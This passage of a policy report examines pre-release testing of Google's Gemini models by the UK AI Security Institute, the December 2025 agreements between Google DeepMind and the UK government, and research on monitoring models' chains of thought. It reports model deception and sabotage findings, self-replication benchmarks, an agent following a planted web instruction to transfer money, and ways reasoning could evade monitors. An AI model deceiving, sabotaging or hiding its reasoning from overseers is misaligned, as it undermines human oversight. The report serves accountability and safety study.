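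Defenders of the letter answered that Google had promised to assess its models before deploying them. They accepted that more openness about internal use might well be better, but Google had not promised that, and openness about public releases was better than nothing. They argued that if a company can drop a promise because a different one would have been wiser, its other safety promises lose much of their value too. The delay to the report worried them mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before launch, and that outsiders had perhaps not tested it at all. At least one critic came to accept that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but still doubted that these particular commitments mattered much.

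The objection is strongest for loss of control and theft, where the danger does not depend on a public launch. It is weaker for misuse, because outsiders who want help with a weapon or a cyber-attack usually cannot use the model until it is released. The launch date therefore matters for much of AISI's work. The objection also does not excuse what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone worried about use inside the company would want AISI to have the model before launch day, but Google provided it afterwards.

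## Gemini releases from August 2025 to summer 2026: access and published results

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given AISI early access. This was much better access than AISI had to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it received only after release. There is much less evidence about the models Google released just before and after Gemini 3. The table shows which of them went through Google's full set of tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, and what Google wrote about outside testing.

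| Release | Date | Google's own tests for severe risks | Outside testing, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Full | Unnamed groups, with some tests unfinished at launch |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Full | Early access for AISI; assessments by three named companies and others |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Relied on Gemini 3 Pro | Relied on the Gemini 3 Pro report |
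| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the upgraded Deep Think | February 2026 | Full | None in the model card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Relied on 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | None in the model card |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Relied on 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | None in the model card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Full | None in the model card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Relied on 3.7 Flash | None in the model card |

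### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, four weeks before TIME reported that AISI had received 2.5 Pro late. The model tests several hypotheses at once, and it did much better than 2.5 Pro in mathematics and coding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the company could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At that level, a model could significantly help someone with few resources to cause a mass casualty event.

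The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who tried to get the model's help with every stage of an attack. They estimated that it was substantially more useful than web searches for some stages. Google added safeguards, including monitoring for misuse, and its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch.

Google wrote that "a small set of specialist independent groups" were testing the model with their own methods, and compared their work to an external audit. The comparison is generous, because an auditor signs the report and finishes it before the accounts are published. Google did not name the groups and had only interim results from them on weapons and cyber-attacks. Their tests for deceptive behaviour were still under way.

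The interim results show that at least some outsiders had access to the model before its public release. AISI may have been one of them, but the model card does not mention it. Google later told TIME that AISI had helped to check Gemini 2.5, but it was responding to criticism of 2.5 Pro, so the statement may not apply to this model.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the launch post

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Subscribers could use it in Google's search engine the same day, as Fortune (2025) reported, and everyone could use it in the Gemini app. The app had more than 650 million monthly users, so any fault the testers missed would have reached the public immediately.

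In their section of the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" in addition to its own tests. They said Google had also obtained independent assessments from "industry experts like Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more".

On launch day, Google described AISI's access in the past tense, so AISI had the model before the public did. Google also partly kept its Seoul promise to explain governments' role. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had waited 157 days to learn when AISI got access.

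Google did not say how early the access was or whether AISI could test the model with its filters off. It credited the companies with assessments but AISI only with access. This may just be a choice of words, but the post does not establish that AISI had finished a test, or had told Google its findings, before the launch. The phrase "bodies like" suggests that at least one other organisation had the same access, perhaps AISI's American counterpart.

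Google held back Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, planning to release it to subscribers some weeks later, after extra safety evaluations and "input from safety testers". Google did not say whether these testers included AISI.

### The Gemini 3 Pro FSF report

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu referred readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for more information, but it contains less about outside testing than they had provided. It mentions neither AISI nor any other outside tester, and refers readers to a longer report.

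Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared by the end of November, at most 12 days after the launch. The comparable results for Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 34 days. The new 25-page report also gave far more detail about outside testing, with findings for every area of risk. But Google called the testers "third party evaluator(s)", without specifying how many there were. It named only Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a randomised trial of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. That trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3.

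The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he did not understand why Google had not named the testers. He hoped they were reputable and perhaps included government institutes, but he saw "nothing to verify that". The launch post partly addresses his concern by naming AISI and three companies, and Google DeepMind named the same three companies in December. But the findings are in a separate document from the names, so outsiders cannot tell which tester found what.

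The unnamed testers reported the following, in Google's summary:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The model might save time for technically trained users. It gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** The testers rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- **Cyber-attacks.** The model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but found hard tasks more difficult.
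- **Manipulation.** In a test with about 75,000 prompts, on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, the model gave few overtly harmful answers.
- **Sabotage of AI research.** The model was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps.
- **Deception.** The model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

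Google's experts accepted that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare real-world situations. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own circumstances. In Google's tests, it solved one of four challenges on stealth and three of eleven on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about where and how it is running. The argument is reasonable as long as both abilities stay weak.

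None of the six findings can be attributed to AISI, because private testers work on the same risks. Apollo Research specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, so it is a more likely source for the findings on sabotage and deception, though this is a guess. AISI's results may not be in the report at all. Google wrote that it chooses its outside testers for their expertise, and it may not count a government institute that receives early access as one of them.

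The outside testers worked on what Google called a "similar earlier version" of the model. Google then compared the two versions, found no material change in capability and ran limited extra tests for weapons risks on the final one. This is a sensible way to start testing early without repeating everything. But Google did the comparison itself and looked mainly at capability, so the outside tests are weaker evidence about the released model's safeguards.

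Google wrote that the outside findings on weapons, cyber-attacks and sabotage were consistent with its own. If they were, that is good evidence that its internal tests missed little. But readers have only Google's summary, and consistency is a loose standard when one side reports a grade of "moderate" and the other a test score.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored significantly higher on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Between the two releases, Google changed its definition of the critical level from a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considers the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm, and it says later analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the old critical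 level either. Even if Google is right, readers can't use its verdicts to compare the two models, because the definition changed between them. An outside tester that used the same scale for both could tell readers whether the danger had gone up or down.

In Google's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models, although Google also gave it better tools. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level.

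### The upgraded Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro

In early 2026 Google released an upgraded Deep Think, at first without safety results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the safety document. Given the "dramatic jump in capabilities", he thought it would be "nuts" if Google had not produced one. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected an initial statement, then said the upgrade did not technically trigger the Framework's requirements. Google added that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

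The upgraded Deep Think turned out to be Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different configuration, and Google released 3.1 Pro soon afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode. The model stayed below every alert threshold except the one for cyber-attacks, which earlier models had already crossed.

Google did not mention outside testers in this card. For more detail, it referred readers to the FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro, which describes outside tests of an early version of the previous model. At the end of July 2026, that report was still the only full one listed on Google DeepMind's safety page.

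By then the report was out of date in ways that matter for the finding on deception. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time at three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google had discounted Gemini 3 Pro's deceptive behaviour partly because that model was weak in this area. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at stealth and its results on other challenges were uneven, so Google's conclusion may well have held. But a new outside test of deception would have been useful, and Google reported none in the card.

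The model also did better than Gemini 3 Pro at AI research tasks, averaging 1.27 against 1.04 on a benchmark where a human reference solution scores 1. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

AISI may have seen Gemini 3.1 Pro even though the model card does not mention the institute. Google also left AISI out of the card for Gemini 3 Pro, after giving it early access to that model. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists Google DeepMind among four companies that have shared frontier models with AISI before deployment. The article was written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is some evidence that early access continued. But it makes a single statement about all four companies and does not specify a Gemini release.

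### The Flash models

Flash models are the faster, cheaper members of the Gemini family. Google assessed most of them by citing its results for another model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* argues that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro and so was unlikely to reach a critical level that Pro had not reached. This argument is sound if Flash is weaker than Pro in every relevant way.

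It is harder to make for the next two models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both rely on Google's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with new tests only for cyber-attacks. Google acknowledged that the newer models excelled at coding and at working as agents, but found no material increase in performance in the areas the Framework covers.

One of those areas is the automation of AI research. In the model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google reported that the model scored 63.9% on a machine-learning engineering benchmark, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49% on a benchmark of long software projects, compared with 12%. Google's conclusion could still be correct, since a model can be much better at engineering exercises and remain far from doing a research team's job. But Google made this judgement itself and used it to decide whether the new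 model needed a full evaluation. An outside tester with early access could have checked the judgement.

Google did run a full evaluation of the next model, which it reported in August in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The model reached the alert threshold for weapons. In both scenarios tested, some experts got accurate and actionable information for every stage of an attack. Google rated the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. Gemini 3.7 Flash was built on 3.6 Flash, released a month earlier. The older model may have been close to the same threshold, but Google had not run the tests that would show whether it was.

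Google did not say in the card whether the experts were its own staff or outsiders, and it named no outside organisation. On launch day it began using the model in Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs around the clock for subscribers in more than 160 countries, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*. An agent that acts while its users are asleep is a good candidate for a government test before release, but Google did not say in the card whether AISI ran one.

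In September, Google relied on the 3.7 results for that model's successor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities in the Framework's areas, and again mentions no outside testers.

### What AISI has published

AISI's broadest publication on its tests is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. AISI grouped the results by subject and plotted them over time to show how much and how quickly the best models had improved. This suits a government that wants to know what to prepare for, but the report is not meant to show how any one company's model performed.

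In 2023, models completed less than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. AISI also measured how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, they found one in about ten minutes for one model and in more than seven hours for another released six months later.

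A third set of results comes from RepliBench, AISI's benchmark that separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. AISI ran it on the five top-performing frontier models in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access. AISI warned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

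None of these results can be traced to Gemini. A Gemini 2.5 model may well have been among the five tested on RepliBench, but AISI did not name them. Gemini 3 Pro was probably not one of them, because AISI would have needed access to it at least seven weeks before launch.

In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, called the findings "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" of how fast AI was advancing. The claim is plausible for the field as a whole, but it does not help someone decide whether to trust a particular version of Gemini.

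The best public evidence that AISI tested Gemini and found serious faults is the New York Times feature of May 2026, which reported major safety gaps in every leading model. That report is too general to show whether Gemini was better or worse protected than its rivals, or whether Google fixed the faults. It also does not point to a failing specific to Google.

AISI still publishes a good deal of research organised by risk. On 26 October 2026 it published two studies on biology, one of which tested whether "leading coding agents" could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Such work helps other researchers and governments, but a Gemini user would learn more from reports like AISI's earlier ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which tied results to a named model. Google's launch post, model card and FSF report for Gemini 3 Pro do not direct readers to any AISI result of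 this kind.

### What a reader can check

Google and the British government receive AISI's detailed findings, while the public mostly gets Google's account of its own decisions. That account shows that AISI had access to Gemini 3 before the launch, how Google's own scores changed between models, and when Google declined to run a full evaluation. It also gives Google's reasons for declining, so readers can judge whether they were good.

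If AISI had found a serious weakness in Gemini 3 Pro a week before the launch, Google might have fixed it in time, released the model and fixed it later, or disagreed and done nothing. The launch post, the model card and the FSF report could have read the same in each case. Readers also could not tell whether AISI had found nothing because it had only a few days to test the model, or because it had only a version with the filters on.

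AISI has good reason to withhold sensitive results, but an attacker would gain little from knowing when it received the model, which version it tested or whether the filters were on. Mowshowitz suggested that named testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release, say that they had no urgent concerns, and publish more careful reports later. Such a confirmation for Gemini 3 Pro would have taken AISI only a few sentences.

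## The two agreements of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 the British government and Google DeepMind announced two memoranda of understanding (MoUs), written statements of what the parties intend to do together. The government MoU, between the technology department and Google, covers public services, science and security, and the government has published it in full. The research MoU, between AISI and Google DeepMind, covers joint studies. Neither side appears to have published its text, so outsiders know it only from what the two have said about it.

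Press accounts tend to treat the two agreements as one. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, presented the research with AISI as part of a single partnership. The UK government had encouraged this by writing in its press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, that "the agreement" would also expand Google DeepMind's partnership with AISI. Accounts also differ on the date, but only because Kahn's article appeared at 7:01 pm in New York, when it was 12:01 am the next day in London.

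Confusing the two agreements matters because they contain different promises. Google promised AISI "priority" access to its models in the government MoU, while the promise to publish findings comes from the announcements of the research MoU. A reader who treats them as one deal could easily conclude that Google agreed to let AISI test each new model and publish the results, but nothing public shows that it did.

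### The government MoU

The parties to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) are the technology secretary, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The text calls Google LLC "Google DeepMind", so an American company formally makes the promises, although the laboratory is in London. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, signed for the government, and Demis Hassabis for Google. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028.

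Google's promises on public services are mostly tentative. It "may offer" engineering help to government departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. It will "explore" a package called Gemini for Government and "seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The Incubator was already trying out a Gemini-based tool called Extract, which turns an old planning document into digital data in 40 seconds. The job currently takes up to two hours, according to *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

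Google's commitments on science are firmer. British researchers "will receive priority access" to its scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, for studying DNA, and the WeatherNext forecasting models. The two sides will also identify useful datasets in fields such as fusion energy and support the launch of automated laboratories in the UK.

Google DeepMind announced a laboratory of this kind at the same time, for research on new materials. *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal* (Claridge, 2025) described it as part of the deal, but the MoU does not mention the laboratory. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the technology department in the House of Lords, said it was an independent project that Google DeepMind was paying for in full. Her answer is republished in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

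### "Priority technical access"

The third part of the MoU, on security, contains the promise that matters most for AISI. The partnership will advance joint research on safety, security and societal resilience, with Google "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". This wording leaves almost everything about the access undecided.

As in Sunak's announcement of June 2023, "priority access" need not mean access before public release. Scientists will also get "priority access", and the government's press release describes the models they will use as Google DeepMind's *existing* ones. Sunak spoke of "early or priority access", whereas the 2025 text omits "early" and sets no deadline for access before a release.

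The word "technical" suggests more access than a customer gets, perhaps to a version of the model with the filters off or the chain of thought visible. The MoU does not specify the level of access.

It also does not list or define the "frontier models". Google could count only its largest models and leave out the Flash family, even though Gemini 3.7 Flash later reached the alert threshold for weapons. It is unclear whether the phrase covers unreleased models that Google uses internally.

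The purpose of the access is also uncertain. The MoU does not mention testing, evaluating or releasing models. Google promises access for joint research, so on a narrow reading it could give AISI a model for a study of chains of thought but not for a test before launch. On a broader reading, testing is one kind of safety research. Both sides probably intended the broader reading, since AISI had been testing Google's models for two years, but the text does not make this clear. The MoU also does not require AISI to publish its findings or Google to act on them.

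If Google again gave AISI a model only after launch, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would be hard to show that Google had broken its promise under this MoU. AISI could still have received the model before other researchers and with more technical access than the public had. Parliamentarians who wanted to complain would probably have to rely on the Seoul commitments again.

Ministers have not clarified the phrase. In January 2026 a member of the Lords asked what the government was doing to ensure that AI was safe and accountable under the partnership, including the work with AISI. Baroness Lloyd repeated the security part of the MoU almost word for word. The same month, an MP asked whether other companies had given AISI access equivalent to what Google gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan said the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or had access to,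 because of commercial and security sensitivities. That policy prevents the public from learning how Google applies the clause.

### How the promise compares with those of rival companies

According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the government had signed MoUs with five AI companies by March 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. The MoUs with OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful to compare with Google DeepMind's, because AISI has tested both companies' models.

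Anthropic signed first, in February 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides undertake to "continue their research collaboration" through AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is more tentative, stating that the work "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither document promises access to models or sets a fixed term.

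Google therefore made the strongest written promise of the three, but this is a poor guide to which company cooperates best. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan named none and referred the MP to the published texts. He added that AISI helped developers to find vulnerabilities in their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "addressed dozens of such issues before releasing their models".

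He did not mention Google there, although the question included it. The omission might be an accident of drafting, or Google may not have wanted the government to discuss its models. It is only weak evidence that Google did less. Still, the two companies he credited with fixing problems before release are the ones whose MoUs contain no promise of access, which suggests that working habits matter more than the wording of the MoUs.

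### Information and cyber defence

Google also promised AISI an "enhanced technical information exchange". It covers the capabilities of frontier AI and its real-world effects, including economic effects, emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating.

This could be as valuable to the government as access to the models. AISI can measure what a finished model does, but a company may see signs of acceleration much earlier, for example if its researchers start handing large parts of their work to AI. In a November 2026 letter reported by The Straits Times, AISI told the prime minister that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI based this on companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. Evidence from inside Google would help with such a judgement, but there is no public sign of whether Google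 supplied any.

The MoU sets no timetable for the exchange and lists no indicators that Google must report, so Google could meet the promise with a monthly set of internal measurements or an occasional conversation. The word "exchange" implies that AISI will share information with Google, though the text does not specify what.

The work on cyber defence is with the wider UK government, not only AISI. The two sides will explore ways to use AI to find and fix threats to the country "at scale". Hassabis and colleagues named two Google tools that the two sides might use. Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for unknown software vulnerabilities, and CodeMender automatically repairs vulnerable code. The MoU does not commit anyone to install either tool or use it to protect any particular system.

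### The terms that limit the MoU

The MoU is "voluntary, not legally binding", so the government could not go to court if Google withheld a model. It creates no financial commitments and no obligation to make a commercial agreement. It has no procedure for settling disagreements and does not require anyone to report on progress. If Google stopped giving AISI access, the government's main options would be to complain privately or publicly, or to cooperate less on the rest of the partnership.

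Taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in competitions for government contracts. Both sides also say they do not intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurement. These terms are more careful than those in the MoUs with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have only a brief sentence on procurement, but they may or may not be enough.

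Under the MoU, any shared data must comply with privacy law, and the parties need a separate agreement before they process personal data between them. The MoU does not cover how AISI should protect Google's trade secrets or which other parts of government may see them. The two sides may well have covered this elsewhere, because the MoU leaves "existing or future binding agreements" unaffected. If there is a binding contract on access to Gemini, it does not seem to be public.

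In the MoU, Google DeepMind also undertakes to support the Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement that the UK and the United States made in September 2025 and that includes closer work between AISI and its American counterpart. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, the two institutes are to improve their understanding of the most advanced models, work towards best practices in measurement and exchange staff. This does not mean that Google must give both institutes the same access.

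### The research MoU

Each side announced the research MoU on its own website. In Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Google DeepMind listed four kinds of cooperation:

- sharing access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas";
- joint reports and publications;
- more collaborative research on security and safety;
- technical discussions about difficult safety problems.

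The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a "two-way collaboration" with shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the teams, but does not mention shared access to models. The two accounts may not conflict, since researchers could hardly study how to monitor Gemini's reasoning without using a model. But only Google has said publicly that the research MoU covers access to its models, and it did not specify which ones or whether AISI could use them outside the joint projects.

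The lists of research subjects also differ. Google lists three: monitoring a model's chain of thought, socioaffective misalignment (behaviour that harms users' wellbeing even though the model follows instructions correctly) and the effects of AI on the economy. AISI's list omits socioaffective misalignment. AISI called its areas "initial", so the wellbeing research may have been due to start later. Alternatively, AISI may have thought it less central to a body that had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The text of the MoU would probably show whether AISI had agreed to all three.

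William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and its director of responsibility, told Kahn that neither side pays the other and that both contribute staff and research resources. He said the work concerned future questions more than present models, and that the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review. He called it "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction", which presumably include AISI's tests of Gemini.

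The same organisations are involved in both research and testing, though he was right that these are different activities. AISI described the research MoU as "an important part" of the technology department's wider partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI was part of that department at the time, so both agreements were ultimately with the same department.

### What changed from the earlier arrangement

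| | Testing before December 2025 | Government MoU | Research MoU, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | A speech, a summit statement and the Seoul commitments | Full text | Announcements and an interview |
| AISI's access to models | "Early or priority access", according to Sunak | "Priority technical access" | Shared models, according to Google |
| Minimum time before release | None known | None | None announced |
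| Publication of findings | No known duty | No duty | Joint reports and publications |
| Length | No known end date | 36 months | Not announced |

The clearest change is that Google has signed a public document that promises AISI access by name. In June 2025 an MP asked the government whether it would discuss Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, answering for the technology department, said it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI had "ongoing discussions" with the major developers, as Parallel Parliament records. A minister asked the same question now could cite a sentence that Hassabis signed. This makes it a little more embarrassing for Google to refuse AISI access altogether, but no more embarrassing to give it late.

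Google DeepMind and the Institute had collaborated on research before the research MoU. Isaac and Larter wrote that the company was broadening the partnership "from testing to include" more foundational research, but they also cited a paper on monitoring chains of thought that both organisations had contributed to earlier in 2025. The research MoU turned occasional collaboration into a standing programme.

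AISI still needs Google's consent to test the company's models. Neither agreement is known to have replaced whatever terms AISI and Google had before, and The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that AISI was still getting models under voluntary agreements.

Google also hasn't become more open about AISI's role since signing. Its clearest statement about early access concerned Gemini 3 and came three weeks before the MoUs. The model cards for the main releases from February to September 2026 do not mention outside testing, and neither side has shown that AISI's access improved in those months.

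In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd said that work on the rest of the government MoU was under way but "still in its early phases for many commitments", including the datasets, according to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026). She did not say how far the work with AISI had got.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Seven months into the MoU's term, the government abolished the department that had signed it. Burnham removed Kendall on 20 July 2026, the day he took office (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). He also cut the post of technology secretary (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*).

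AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy and public sector AI adoption, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July. The Cabinet Office was acting as AISI's parent department by 23 September, when it announced a new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, the page on AISI's website for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described AISI as part of its old department, most likely because the footer was outdated.

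There is no similar statement about the government MoU. The fact sheet does not mention agreements with companies, and there seems to be no public notice that the government has transferred, amended or ended the MoU. It probably remains in force, because Kendall signed for the Crown, which continues whatever happens to a department, and the 36 months have not run out.

Responsibility for carrying it out is probably now split between two departments. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AISI and the adoption of AI in public services, so it would naturally take on those parts. The science part seems to belong with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were still asking ministers where the old department's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’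 being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

The move may make little difference to AISI's daily work with Google, because AISI still deals with the same company. It matters more if Google withholds a model. The MoU names a technology secretary, who could have raised that with Hassabis, but the post no longer exists. Narayan, now the AI minister, or the Cabinet Office could do it instead, but the government has not said publicly who is responsible for holding Google to the agreement.

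## The joint research on reasoning, wellbeing and work

AISI and Google DeepMind chose to study together whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do, whether an assistant can harm its user while following every instruction, and how AI will change employment. In December 2025 they promised to publish their findings, but no joint paper seems to have come out yet.

The AI Security Institute lists its papers, partnerships and incidents on its blog. Between the announcement of the research MoU and 26 October 2026, it announced no joint study with Google DeepMind there. It did announce new partnerships with Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs in that period, so it would probably have announced a large joint report too. It might not have announced a smaller paper, and ten months is a short time for some of this research. The rest of this section therefore mostly covers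 the work that the partnership builds on and what each side and other researchers have published separately.

### Reading a model's reasoning

People or another AI model can check a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble before the model acts. If they find something suspicious, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it.

The joint work starts from an earlier paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), whose 41 authors included eleven from Google DeepMind, six from AISI, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. They wrote as individuals, not for their employers. The paper presents an argument and recommendations but no new experiments.

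A reasoning model may write down a plan to misbehave because of how developers train it. They mostly reward correct final answers and do not grade the steps that lead to them. The model therefore learns to keep bad intentions out of its answers, but is under much less pressure to keep them out of its reasoning. In earlier experiments, models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. One wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that saw only the transfer might have taken it for an ordinary payment, but one that also read the reasoning could see that an outsider had planted an instruction on a web page.

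Reading a model's reasoning can also help an evaluator like AISI interpret its own tests. The reasoning may show that the model failed a task because a tool was broken rather than because it lacked the ability, or that it recognised that it was being tested and might behave differently elsewhere.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the reasoning a model writes out to be informative. One is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This tendency is useful but not dependable, because it could weaken if training changes or if a model is aware that someone is reading.

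The stronger reason is that models have to write out their reasoning on longer problems. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each piece of text. A higher layer's result can return to a lower layer only if the model writes it out and reads it back in. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a row the model can take without writing. Beyond that limit, it must use the text as working memory, much as a person needs paper for long division.

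This shows that *some* of the reasoning for a hard task must pass through the text, but not that people can understand the text or that the incriminating part is in it. Models write readable reasoning mainly because they first learned from human writing. It is also uncertain whether the worst harms need much reasoning. The authors think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage. But as people give AI more important tasks, a model may be able to do serious damage with a simple action. An innocent chain of thought is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though an incriminating one is good evidence of a problem.

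### What could make the reasoning unreadable

The authors identify four developments that could make this kind of monitoring less useful or end it:

- Developers may train models much longer on correct answers alone. Nothing in that training rewards ordinary English, so the text could drift into something people cannot follow.
- They may also grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite. A model could then learn to write steps that look good instead of the ones it used.
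- Grading only the answers can have a similar effect. The same parts of a model produce both answers and reasoning, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too.
- New designs may let a model carry out long reasoning in its internal numbers, without writing it down.

The authors ask developers to measure how well monitoring the chain of thought works, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. A developer that saw monitorability fall during training might, for instance, go back to an earlier checkpoint. The authors don't ask developers to preserve the chain of thought in all circumstances, because grading the reasoning might make some models safer, and a firm promise never to do it could rule out a better safety method.

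The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to all users. Showing it would let users report problems, but would also give companies a reason to make the reasoning look respectable, which could destroy its value.

### Google DeepMind's measurements in 2025

Google DeepMind's researchers tested the argument from necessity in July 2025. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiments. On sufficiently difficult tasks, models needed the chain of thought to reach the answer, and they then struggled to evade a monitor that could read it. On easy tasks, the model may in effect settle on an answer first and then write the chain of thought as a justification.

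In October the researchers added a less demanding test that a developer could run on every new model. They gave five models hard questions from four sets, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and kept only the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the reasoning behind each answer on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer.

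The researchers first checked the grader by damaging good reasoning on purpose. When they turned the text into nonsense or another unreadable form, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed steps, coverage fell. The undamaged reasoning of the five models scored as follows:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
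| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

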